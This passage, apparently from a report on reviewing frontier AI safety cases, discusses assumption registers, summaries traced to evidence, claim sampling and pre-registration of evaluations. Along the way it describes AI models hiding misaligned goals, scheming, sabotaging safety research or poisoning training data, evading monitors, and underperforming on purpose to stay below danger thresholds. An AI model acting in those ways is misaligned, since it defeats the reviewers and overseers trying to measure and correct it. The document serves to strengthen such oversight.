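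Removing the premise leaves the top-level claim formally intact but with far less evidence behind it. DeepMind argued that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacked at least one. Without the premise, nobody knows how much stealth is enough, so the model's failures on the stealth tests no longer rule out harm and the case depends entirely on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven tests of that ability were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. The reviewers considered the results only weak evidence about a deployed model.

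### METR's assurance checklist

The register above is an outsider's reconstruction, but METR used a similar list during a live review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. Near the start, it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had already used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

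Some items concerned METR's access, such as whether it could see the model's raw reasoning and get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally. On training, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had done no undisclosed training to make the model worse at a capability relevant to Anthropic's safety thresholds. It also asked whether the model had ever received negative reward for writing about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought.

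METR then asked for details on five subjects, including the training pressure on the chain of thought, which Anthropic had at first called negligible. Anthropic's second look at the matter led it to revise its report and also affected METR's findings. METR objected that the model might hide misaligned goals without ever putting them into words, and it rated this objection as significant. Such hiding seemed more likely if training had discouraged the model from stating those goals. Anthropic later described, in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had addressed such pressure on three of its models.

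With only the checklist, METR would have been left with Anthropic's first answer, because the company looked further only when METR asked for details. The wording of some items makes incomplete answers likely. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that there was "no known reason" to distrust the model's written reasoning, which a developer can honestly do without having looked for one. A better form would have developers state who checked, how and when.

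METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to let employees read them, and to let METR interview people who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack. By the time of publication METR had interviewed only one employee, who described nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers. One interview is little protection against an error that the whole company shares. Outsiders can read METR's questions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish, so they have to trust that METR followed up thoroughly.

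### Who decides what goes on the list

If the developer writes the register, it also decides which assumptions count as essential to the safety case. It could list thirty safe ones and leave out the one it cannot defend, and the register would still look thorough. This is a serious objection. RAND's planners faced a version of it when organisational politics affected which assumptions leaders regarded as important. They recommended that planners list as many important assumptions as they can, and that only the leadership, or someone with its explicit authority, shorten the list. For a safety case, the developer should also have to show reviewers each deletion and the reason for it.

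Reviewers can go further and list the assumptions themselves before they see the developer's list. Any assumption missing from the developer's list is a good place to start asking questions. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this order for several parts of a review, so that the developer's framing does not influence them. This is practical for METR, which has tested many models and knows what usually goes wrong, but a government office reviewing its first AI safety case would find it harder.

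Both sides can test an assumption without relying on anyone's sense of importance by deleting it, along with every step that needs it, and checking whether what remains still supports the top-level claim. But deleting assumptions one at a time can miss a common weakness. In the DeepMind case, the stealth tests and the situational-awareness tests look like separate supports, and the claim may still hold if either is removed. Both depend on the assumption that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Unless someone has written that assumption down and linked it to both sets of tests, a reviewer could remove each set in turn and conclude that the case was robust.

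### Long lists and missing entries

Registers also tend to grow. An author who fears blame for an omission will list everything, even the assumption that the electricity will stay on, and the important entries become hard to find among the trivial ones. Dewar and colleagues set no fixed limit but thought 2,000 assumptions were clearly too many. They preferred to start with a long list, then set aside the assumptions that could not plausibly fail within the planning period.

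Reviewers of a safety case should rank its assumptions by doubt as well as importance. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 0.59 probability of all being true, compared with 0.67 for forty such assumptions at 99%. A reviewer with a week would do better to spend it on the five. A developer could therefore use the first page of its register for the ten or so most doubtful assumptions that its case depends on, and list the rest after them in order. If an assumption that failed had been listed thirty-fifth, outsiders would have a specific reason to question the developer's judgement.

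The hardest objection to a register is that nobody can list an assumption they have not noticed. RAND accepted that planners can never know when they have found every assumption, but expected them to find more through repeated rounds. Dewar suggested showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because a fresh reader may see that something obvious is missing. Dewar reports that people found some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

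The AI reviews include examples of such assumptions. Anthropic concluded that sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data would require complex actions, but did not explain how it had judged the complexity. METR pointed out that the argument might depend on this judgement, since sabotage might be within reach of current models if the company took no precautions. The DeepMind reviewers noted early on that the case treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part, but they did not develop the point. Outsiders noticed these assumptions more easily because they had not spent months inside the project.

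It is not clear how much registers reduce surprises. Dewar admits that the surprises his method has prevented are hard to count, and his evidence comes mostly from individual clients. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, and the market turned before the company had finished considering the alternative. RAND's users found the method useful, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects with and without it. No such comparison exists for AI safety cases either. Reviewers could begin one with little effort by recording whether each serious error they find involved a listed assumption, an unlisted one or no assumption.

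### Whether the people deciding understand the list

Even a complete register is useful only if it influences decisions. The Nimrod's hazard log included the fire risk from the hot duct, and the people responsible rated it tolerable. A manager approving an AI release could likewise sign a good register without being able to explain any of it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, try to make understanding visible. They argue that a well-made safety case used to be good evidence that at least its authors understood the system. It is becoming less reliable evidence as companies work faster and use AI to write documents that may be coherent without anyone having thought them through.

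The method has two parts. The first, an "Understanding Basis", explains why the reasoning holds together, how it connects to evidence, whether it agrees with outside sources, and which simplifications are false but "true enough" for the decision. These simplifications also belong in an assumption register, because a team that has used an approximation for months can easily forget that it is one. In the second part, a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. Assessors can test whether the person can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it.

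The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. An executive might write that she cannot follow the statistical argument for the stealth tests and is relying on a named colleague. A reviewer can then question the colleague and ask whether too many other signatories are relying on the same person.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, taking DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. Working through the company's decision led them to withdraw the inherited oversight premise and develop a new argument about overseeing the agent's code. This is encouraging, but Barrett and Bloomfield had already criticised that premise in the DeepMind review, so they knew of the weakness. The team also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but has not yet tried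 them on anyone. Executives may resist being tested before a product launch, and a company could coach them to pass. A reviewer could start more simply by choosing one assumption in the register and asking the person who will sign the decision what would happen if it were false.

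## The case for a short summary traced to the evidence

An assumption register lists what a safety case takes for granted. The rest of the case consists of claims that its authors believe they have shown, and a reviewer who doubts one of them needs to quickly find the test result or calculation behind it. A layered case is meant to make this possible. It has a short summary report at the top that makes sense on its own, the full argument in the documents beneath, and the evidence at the bottom. Links join each claim to whatever supports it, a property engineers call traceability.

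A short summary linked to the full evidence would settle much of the dispute about length, because authors can keep everything an outsider might need while readers start with a document short enough to finish. But many readers never go past the summary, as Rohin Shah found when he asked policy specialists about Google's test papers. Someone therefore has to check that the evidence supports the summary.

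### What the nuclear regulator expects

In its 2022 guide, which it has since shortened, ONR expected the top document for a nuclear plant to describe the facility, summarise the main hazards and what controls them, and give the main conclusions. It should be "meaningful if read in isolation" and refer to the rest of the safety case. In ONR's example, reports on individual facilities come next, then justifications of the design and operation, and finally the calculations, experimental results and reliability data.

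An author could do all this and still leave out the safety case's weaknesses. ONR therefore wants potential weaknesses in the design or the argument clearly identified, and suggests doing so in the summary and main conclusions. Authors should also explain what they have done about each weakness and how they will resolve anything outstanding. A reviewer with two days can start with these weaknesses. If the reviewer then finds a serious weakness in the lower layers that is missing from the top one, the authors have broken a stated requirement, even if they thought it was minor.

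ONR also warns inspectors about cases that have plenty of arguments and evidence but no clear top-level claims, and suggests that it may not be appropriate to assess such a case until its authors establish those claims. Inspectors judge a case on all the available information, including information the operator doesn't regard as part of the case. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not dismiss an unfavourable result just because it appeared in a different system card.

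In British defence, a "Safety Case Report" summarises the arguments and evidence of the full safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows the evidence to be kept in several places as long as it is preserved "in a traceable way". The ministry also wants derived safety requirements to be traceable to and from their source. Tracing in both directions is useful for claims too, because a reviewer can start from a claim and check whether it has support, or start from a bad test result and find the claims it should have weakened.

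### The Common Technical Document

A company that wants to sell a new medicine submits its evidence in a standard layered format, the Common Technical Document. Regulators and drug companies agreed on it through the International Council for Harmonisation, and authorities in the European Union, the United States, Japan and elsewhere require or strongly recommend it. Module 1 holds regional forms and the proposed label, and Module 2 holds the overviews and summaries. Modules 3 to 5 contain the detailed material on manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and studies in people.

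The figures below for the clinical part come from *M4E(R2)* (2017), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They are recommendations, and length can vary with the complexity of the application.

| Layer | Suggested length | What the company puts there | What reviewers do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to Module 2 | One page | The type of drug, how it works and its proposed use | Get their bearings |
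| Clinical Overview | About 30 pages | Its own critical analysis, including limitations and unresolved issues | Examine the company's reasoning. Staff reviewing other parts use it for reference |
| Clinical Summary | 50 to 400 pages, without attached tables | A factual account of all the clinical information, with links to the full reports | Take data from it for their own assessment and compare results across studies |
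| Clinical study reports (Module 5) | No suggested figure | The full reports and a list of all clinical studies | Check figures and look for details missing from the layers above |

According to *Guidance for Industry*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, the range for the Clinical Summary assumes that the medicine treats one condition. The template that Bosnia and Herzegovina's medicines agency, ALMBIH (2024), gives applicants has a separate overview for animal and laboratory data, also of about 30 pages. At 500 words a page, that is 15,000 words, or roughly four hours of careful reading.

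The most useful feature for a safety case is that the company interprets its results in one document, the overview, and reports them in another, the summary, so a reviewer knows which sentences are opinion. In the overview, FDA wants the company to consider all relevant data, "whether positive or negative", to note trials that ended early, and to explain why it disregarded any trial that appears sound. The company should also explore unresolved issues and explain why they should not prevent approval. A reviewer can use the list of studies in Module 5 to notice a trial that the overview omits. AI system cards generally have no such list of the tests a developer ran.

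### How far assessors trust the upper layers

European assessors write their own report on each medicine by day 80 of the procedure, copying data from Modules 2 to 5 and often combining several documents into one table. To save them time, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked companies to fill in the factual parts in advance. EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026) covers 11 applications. Most assessors found that the pre-written text saved them no time, because they still had to verify it, add missing information and remove promotional wording. In some cases they had to rebuild the section on clinical safety because the company had used the wrong data. EMA reports that a median of 74% of the companies' text on clinical efficacy and 64% of their text on clinical safety remained in the final reports.

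Much of the slant was innocent, because most companies had reused text from their Module 2 overviews, where interpretation belongs. The pilot was also small, and FDA's cancer reviewers have reported good results from a similar scheme. But all the European assessors agreed that the pre-filled tables had saved time, and EMA now recommends asking for only the tables in the clinical and non-clinical reports. An AI developer could likewise report its results in a table with fixed columns for the model version, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the score, and use prose only to interpret them.

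Some reviewers also benefit from seeing the data behind the study reports. Companies normally send European assessors summaries or lists of patients in PDF files, which are hard to analyse, according to *Interim-Report on EMA's Clinical Study Data Proof-of-Concept Pilot*. In a second pilot, companies volunteered data on individual patients that assessors could analyse themselves. In EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, which covers the first five procedures, 83% of survey respondents saw some added value in having the data from the start. The benefits included insights "not apparent in summarised data". These were the opinions of pilot participants, who thought statistical re-analysis most valuable for complex or contentious medicines. Klinglmueller, presenting the interim results, advised against routine re-analysis because the questions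 it can answer may not be the ones that block approval.

Drug regulators are nevertheless preparing to rely more on the upper layer for manufacturing quality. A May 2025 draft, published as FDA's *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*, would make the quality overview "the basis for regulatory assessment" and Module 3 a repository of supporting detail. The comments on the draft fill 145 pages, and the council was still reviewing them in early 2026, according to *ICH M4Q(R2): List of comments published*. If reviewers spend less time in the lower layer, they will find fewer broken links by chance, and deliberate checks will become more important.

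### Following one claim down

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. This claim is easy to trace at first, because the section on this risk begins on page 57 and turns to what the models can do on page 58.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 cannot easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk from automating any kind of research is very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the main evidence is a survey of 16 employees, some of whom changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Their first answers are in the Opus 4.6 system card.

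Public readers can trace the evidence only as far as that card, whereas METR saw the questionnaire in confidence. Any reader could have noticed the survey's small sample, one of the faults METR (2026) found, but only someone with the questionnaire could have noticed the coarse answer options and the framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Finding this gap in the argument required no special access, and better links to the evidence would not fix it.

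Anthropic has since admitted that its evidence for this kind of claim has become weaker. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident about an unreleased system, "Model 2", in its August 2026 report than in earlier assessments, because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured gains in capability. ONR would want an admission like this in the summary.

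### Thirty claims at random

Tracing one claim to its evidence reveals little about the hundreds of others in a long case, so a reviewer can check a random sample. The reviewer numbers the claims in the summary and the main argument, draws 30 with a random number generator and traces each one. The developer should not know in advance which claims will be drawn. A claim passes if the reviewer reaches an actual result that comes from the model and setup the claim describes and supports the claim as worded. A link that leads only to another summary counts as a failure. At 20 minutes a claim, the check takes ten hours.

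Suppose a share *p* of all the trails in the case is broken. The probability that 30 randomly chosen trails all hold is then (1 − *p*)^30, which is about 4% when *p* is 10% and about 5% when *p* is 9.5%. If none of the 30 fails, the reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the trails are broken. If one fails, the limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 trails without a failure, so the test is quick only if a rough answer is enough.

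A random sample of claims can show no broken evidence trails even when the case contains a dangerous error. If a case has 600 claims and a sample of 30 is clean, more than 50 trails could still be broken. If only one claim is both broken and essential to the top-level claim, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore trace every claim that the conclusion depends on, and use the random sample to judge how carefully the authors linked the rest to evidence.

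Passing the test also doesn't show that the evidence is good. An unbroken trail can lead to a badly designed test, and the conclusion may not follow from the claims even if each claim is supported. But a trail may be broken only because a true claim cites the wrong page, so the reviewer should ask the developer to repair the trail before drawing conclusions.

### Summaries that read better than the body

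One objection is that authors will polish the summary and readers who stop there will believe it. Experiments with slanted summaries suggest that even trained readers are vulnerable. Tracing claims to the evidence offers only partial protection, because authors can mislead by omission. Anthropic left the hidden safeguard out of the executive summary of its Fable 5 card, and a reviewer could have confirmed every sentence in that summary without learning that the safeguard existed.

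The remedy is for the reviewer to also draw 30 results at random from the evidence and check whether any of them would surprise someone who had read only the summary. The same arithmetic applies, though deciding what counts as a surprise takes more judgement than checking a link. The sample is useful only if the developer lists every test it ran, as drug companies do for clinical studies, because otherwise the reviewer can draw only from the results the developer chose to keep.

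### Links that decay

AI developers replace their models every few months and revise their documents even more often. In its executive summary for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic supports its view of the model's alignment partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. For Fable 5, the reader has to go back to the assessment of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic gives the overall risk as "Very low, but higher than for previous models." Authors can easily drop the last six words when they repeat a rating in a later summary. The August risk report does not solve this problem because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, it covers events only up to 15 July.

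Corrections cause trouble even within a single document. In the days after publishing its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and reworded a commitment about future models to match an earlier card. An early copy without the list of changes is still online at a different address, so two people citing the card may be reading different texts. Those changes were small, but a correction to the Fable 5 card was more serious for traceability. Anthropic had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark that it had not yet made in the runs behind the published scores, so a reader checking how the scores were produced would have found the wrong method.

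Changelogs like Anthropic's help. Developers could also link each claim to a dated, permanent copy of its source and identify the exact version of the model tested. ONR expects operators to keep a safety case up to date, and to identify and archive the documents they replace. When a developer reuses an old assessment for a new model, the reviewer could draw all 30 claims from those carried over. These are the most likely to fail the requirement that the evidence come from the same model, and the developer would have to explain why each old result still applies.

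### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Some evidence has to stay confidential, such as the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge or the details of a security system. Drug companies also keep some information from the public, but the regulator receives the full study reports and can still trace claims to the evidence. Outside reviewers of AI usually have no right to see the equivalent evidence.

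When a developer withholds a document, it can still mark where the public trail stops. The entry could give the document's title and date, the reason for withholding it, a summary of the result and the name of any outsider who has read it. A reviewer working from public documents would record such claims separately from passes and failures. If five of the 30 trails end this way and the other 25 hold, the upper limit on the share of broken trails rises to about 11%, and it applies only to claims with public evidence. A second reviewer with confidential access could follow those five and publish how many held, without revealing what the documents contain.

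## The case for fixing tests and reporting rules in advance

A reviewer can follow every link in a safety case to a genuine result and still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer reported only the favourable tests, runs or analyses. Making the document shorter, clearer or better linked does not reveal this selective presentation. Medicine and psychology usually address it through pre-registration, which means recording the tests, pass marks and reporting rules, with a date, before anyone knows the results.

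Suppose a dangerous model would look safe on any one test with probability 0.2. If the developer runs ten independent tests, the model will look safe on at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, and on at least two with probability of about 0.62. The developer could then report two passes, and readers would see no sign of the other eight tests.

If a developer runs several tests and reports only the best result, that result can be almost worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model would pass each test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous model with probability 0.2. If the developer named one test beforehand, a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the developer ran ten independent tests and reported the best result, a dangerous model would pass at least one with probability 0.89, so a reported pass is only about 1.1 times as likely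 from a safe model. The safety case could describe the pass in the same words either way. Real tests of one ability tend to agree, which lowers the 0.89 towards 0.2, but developers use several tests because the results do not always agree.

### How later choices change a score

A team can select a result without meaning to deceive anyone, because every test involves dozens of small choices. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, listed 29 kinds of choice in a single study of six leading models. In a follow-up, five models scored differently on the same questions depending on how they had to answer. On a test of social bias, they scored 94.3% when choosing from a list and 99.2% when answering in their own words. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, they scored 33.7% and 53.3%. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps come from the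 measurement and not from a change in the models. A developer that tried both formats and published the better score could gain almost 20 points on the sycophancy test without making its model any safer.

If reporting rules aren't fixed in advance, companies can see their scores before choosing which to publish. This has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

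Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they measured the advantage of repeated submissions themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The first gap is well within the margin of error, so a company that can resubmit a model can publish a higher score that is due to chance. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclosed this, and anyone with access could repeat the experiment. The researchers recommended that the organisers publish every score and allow no retractions.

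The choice of test version can also mislead readers even when nobody picks the version to get a particular result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which a model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI did not ignore SecureBio's recommended method, which had not been published when OpenAI wrote its report. But a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 knew no more than o1 about troubleshooting virology experiments.

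### What the developer writes down

Registering an evaluation fixes these choices before anyone knows which result they would favour. The entries below are for a hypothetical test of whether a model can sabotage its work without being caught.

| Field | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model sabotage a coding task without its monitor noticing? | Presenting the result as the answer to an easier question |
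| Test set | 200 numbered tasks, held by an outside tester | Dropping the tasks with awkward results |
| Effort spent drawing out ability | Two engineers for three weeks, 50 attempts per task, safeguards off | Giving up on better prompts once the score looks low enough |
| Pass mark | The monitor misses sabotage in no more than four tasks | Moving the mark to fit the score |
| Number of runs | Five full runs | Reporting one lucky run |
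| Stopping rule | Testing ends after the fifth run, whatever the scores | Running the test again until it gives a good score |
| Reporting | The average and worst run, every failed run and every other test of this ability | Leaving out bad news |

The plan also needs a rule for unusable answers, since an empty response could be scored as safe, unsafe or missing. Gringras had 625 empty responses and excluded them under a registered rule. The effort field should record whether safeguards are on, because a model that refuses every question looks incapable even if it could answer once someone bypasses the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that developers rarely report tests both with and without safeguards.

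A developer that runs several tests should also register how it will combine the results. Suppose it commits to calling the model safe only if the model passes at least eight of the ten tests. With the figures used earlier, a safe model would meet that rule about 93% of the time, and a dangerous one less than once in 10,000 times. The same ten tests provided almost no evidence when the developer could choose which ones to report. If the tests share a weakness, a dangerous model would meet the rule more often, but meeting it would still be much stronger evidence of safety than a favourable selection of results.

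A plan registered in advance also gives a reviewer with little time a short list of what the safety case should contain. If Anthropic had registered its employee survey on automated research, for example, it would have had to say beforehand how it would treat missing answers and whether answers given after a follow-up would replace the first ones.

### Who keeps the record

A date on the developer's own file proves little about when the plan was written. Researchers usually deposit their plans on a public site that stamps the date, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. A developer with sensitive tests could instead give the plan to a government institute or publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can't learn the tests from the hash, but when the plan is released they can use it to check that the plan hasn't changed.

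However, a developer could publish hashes for ten plans and reveal only the one that worked out well. An outside holder should therefore store the plans and publish how many the developer submitted.

A drug company cannot know a trial's result before patients have taken the drug, but an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon and register it afterwards if the score is good. Developers could prevent this by registering the test before the model finishes training, or by committing to a pass mark before an outside tester writes the questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks for a public, time-stamped plan before anyone builds the test, including the criteria for choosing and excluding tasks.

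Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, accept that keeping to a plan is not always feasible or even desirable. They are concerned about changes that researchers do not disclose, because few readers will look up the original plan. Gringras published a table of nine departures from the plan, with the registered version beside what happened. One was a configuration error that halved the maximum length of some answers, and another was the addition of a sixth model.

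A log of changes can become too long to check. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of how evaluation choices affect rankings, records 147 amendments, so it also discloses any amendment that touched a hypothesis at the point of use. A developer could do the same for changes that affect the top-level claim and leave minor ones, such as corrected file names, only in the log.

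### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

The best-known figures from medicine come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

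Kaplan and Irvin found that trials compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not account for the drop. Industry sponsorship does not account for it either, and they had expected sponsorship to push results the other way. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. Without a declared main outcome, the investigators could have presented those 12 trials as successes.

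This is a before-and-after comparison, and the two periods differ in more than registration. Drug companies may have had fewer effective heart drugs left to find in the later period. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so some investigators probably registered partway through. The 12 trials with other positive outcomes are better evidence than the fall from 57% to 8%, because they show directly how much room there was to select a positive outcome.

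Psychology has a stricter format, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible reason for the difference. Researchers may also choose the registered format for ideas they doubt, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

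Filing a plan achieves less on its own. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 registered plans with the articles that followed. About 52% of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added an unregistered one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. These changes could be counted only because the plans were on file. A safety case needs a reviewer who compares the plan with the published results and asks about every difference.

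The lesson from medicine does not carry over directly, because a drug company usually hopes to find an effect, whereas an AI developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find none. The developer can get that result through careless prompting, too few attempts or a small sample, without hiding anything. The reporting fields for effort and number of runs therefore matter more in a safety case than in a drug trial.

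### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for reporting these tests, and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers who follow it report the number of test questions and runs, the effort spent drawing out the model's ability, and both typical and best scores, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than a reassuring average.

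STREAM also asks what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company shares its conditions with the British and American AI institutes before testing. It would raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions were met, such as the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, or testers getting past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. A reviewer could check in minutes whether a rule like this had been met.

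Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine. The sample is small but not unfairly chosen, since all three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed at the time.

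Other groups have since asked for much the same thing. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, and some of its co-authors work at the European Commission's AI Office. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against running three trials and publishing only the one with a positive result. But Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, none of the 635 benchmarks covered by Evaluation Cards had an entry in the field for pre-registration. This figure is second-hand, from a funding pitch for a tool that would verify such records, so it needs checking.

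In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR recommended a simpler step, which was to make more predictions about how models will perform. Without a prediction, a score of 20% on a test of hacking skill would look safe to a reviewer. If the developer had predicted 45%, the low score might still be good news, but it might also mean that the test environment was broken or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

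### A registered trial in a laboratory

At least one large safety evaluation has followed most of this advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave them eight weeks, and randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models.

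The researchers registered the main outcome, completing three core tasks, before the participants started. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Other figures from the same trial suggest that AI did help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company wanting to reassure regulators would quote the result above, while a campaigner wanting to alarm them would quote these figures. Because the trial was registered, readers know which comparison the researchers chose before they had any results, and Hong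 and colleagues state that the pooled analysis was not planned in advance.

The researchers also changed their plan openly. After the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial began, also before they could see who was in which group.

Registration did not make the trial's main result conclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. These recorded predictions show that the trial was much harder than expected. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A safety case would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that AI gives beginners no help, and Hong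 and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

Gringras's study guarded against this mistake by setting a margin of two percentage points in advance and counting two conditions as equivalent only if the data ruled out a larger difference. An AI developer claiming that its model lacks an ability could also register a margin in advance, and a small or careless test would then fail to support the claim.

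### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers often continue training a model while others test it, and a plan written for one version may not suit the next. Hong and colleagues responded by giving participants new models from the same three companies as these were released, including GPT-5 partway through the trial. They reported the dates, so readers know most of the work involved older models.

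Researchers increasingly use AI models to label data, and can adjust the instructions until the labels support the conclusion they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle the method on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They cannot tune the method to that model because it does not exist when they register.

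They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 a model would label as written by AI, when the true figure was presumably none. Across 20 models, about 73% of the set-ups that gave a false result on one model did not do so on the next. They then registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next model. Six of the seven set-ups that had given false results on the previous model did not do so on the new one. Some of this was probably chance, because the threshold for a false result was only three percentage points and one of the tests used 100 items. But the method also works against false results that come from luck, since those should disappear on a second try.

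A safety team could similarly use the current model to settle its tests before the next one finishes training, and name the version to test, such as the final candidate for release. But if, as the same experiment suggests, instructions tuned to one model often stop working on the next, prompts that drew out the old model's full ability may not draw out the new one's. The developer should therefore register how much effort it will make and which methods it will try, but leave the exact wording of the prompts open.

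### Exploration, leaks and weak tests

Evaluators often find the most worrying behaviour by trying things nobody planned. A rule that only registered tests count would exclude these findings, so the safety case should report unplanned results in their own section, labelled as unplanned. An unplanned test that finds a dangerous ability is a reason to stop and investigate, but one that finds nothing should add little reassurance, because the reader cannot know how many others the team tried.

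Developers may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to reduce to a formula in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that developers register an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. A developer could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why.

A stronger reason for holding back details is that a published plan may end up in the next model's training data. That model could then recognise the test or, worse, underperform by just enough to stay below the danger threshold. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the topic and the hash, and leaving the questions and pass mark with an outside party until testing ends.

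Fixing a test in advance does not make it a better test. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* says that registering "offers no guarantees of greater construct validity", meaning that a test may still fail to measure what it is supposed to. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy and later realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether the model used a self-attention mechanism. Gringras then added a proper sycophancy test, kept the original questions as a comparison and reported the mistake. A reviewer who had read ten of the questions before the study began could have caught it. Reviewers of a safety case should likewise see the test plan while the developer can still change it, and ask how a dangerous model might pass each test.

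## The case for strengthening the reviewers, including with AI

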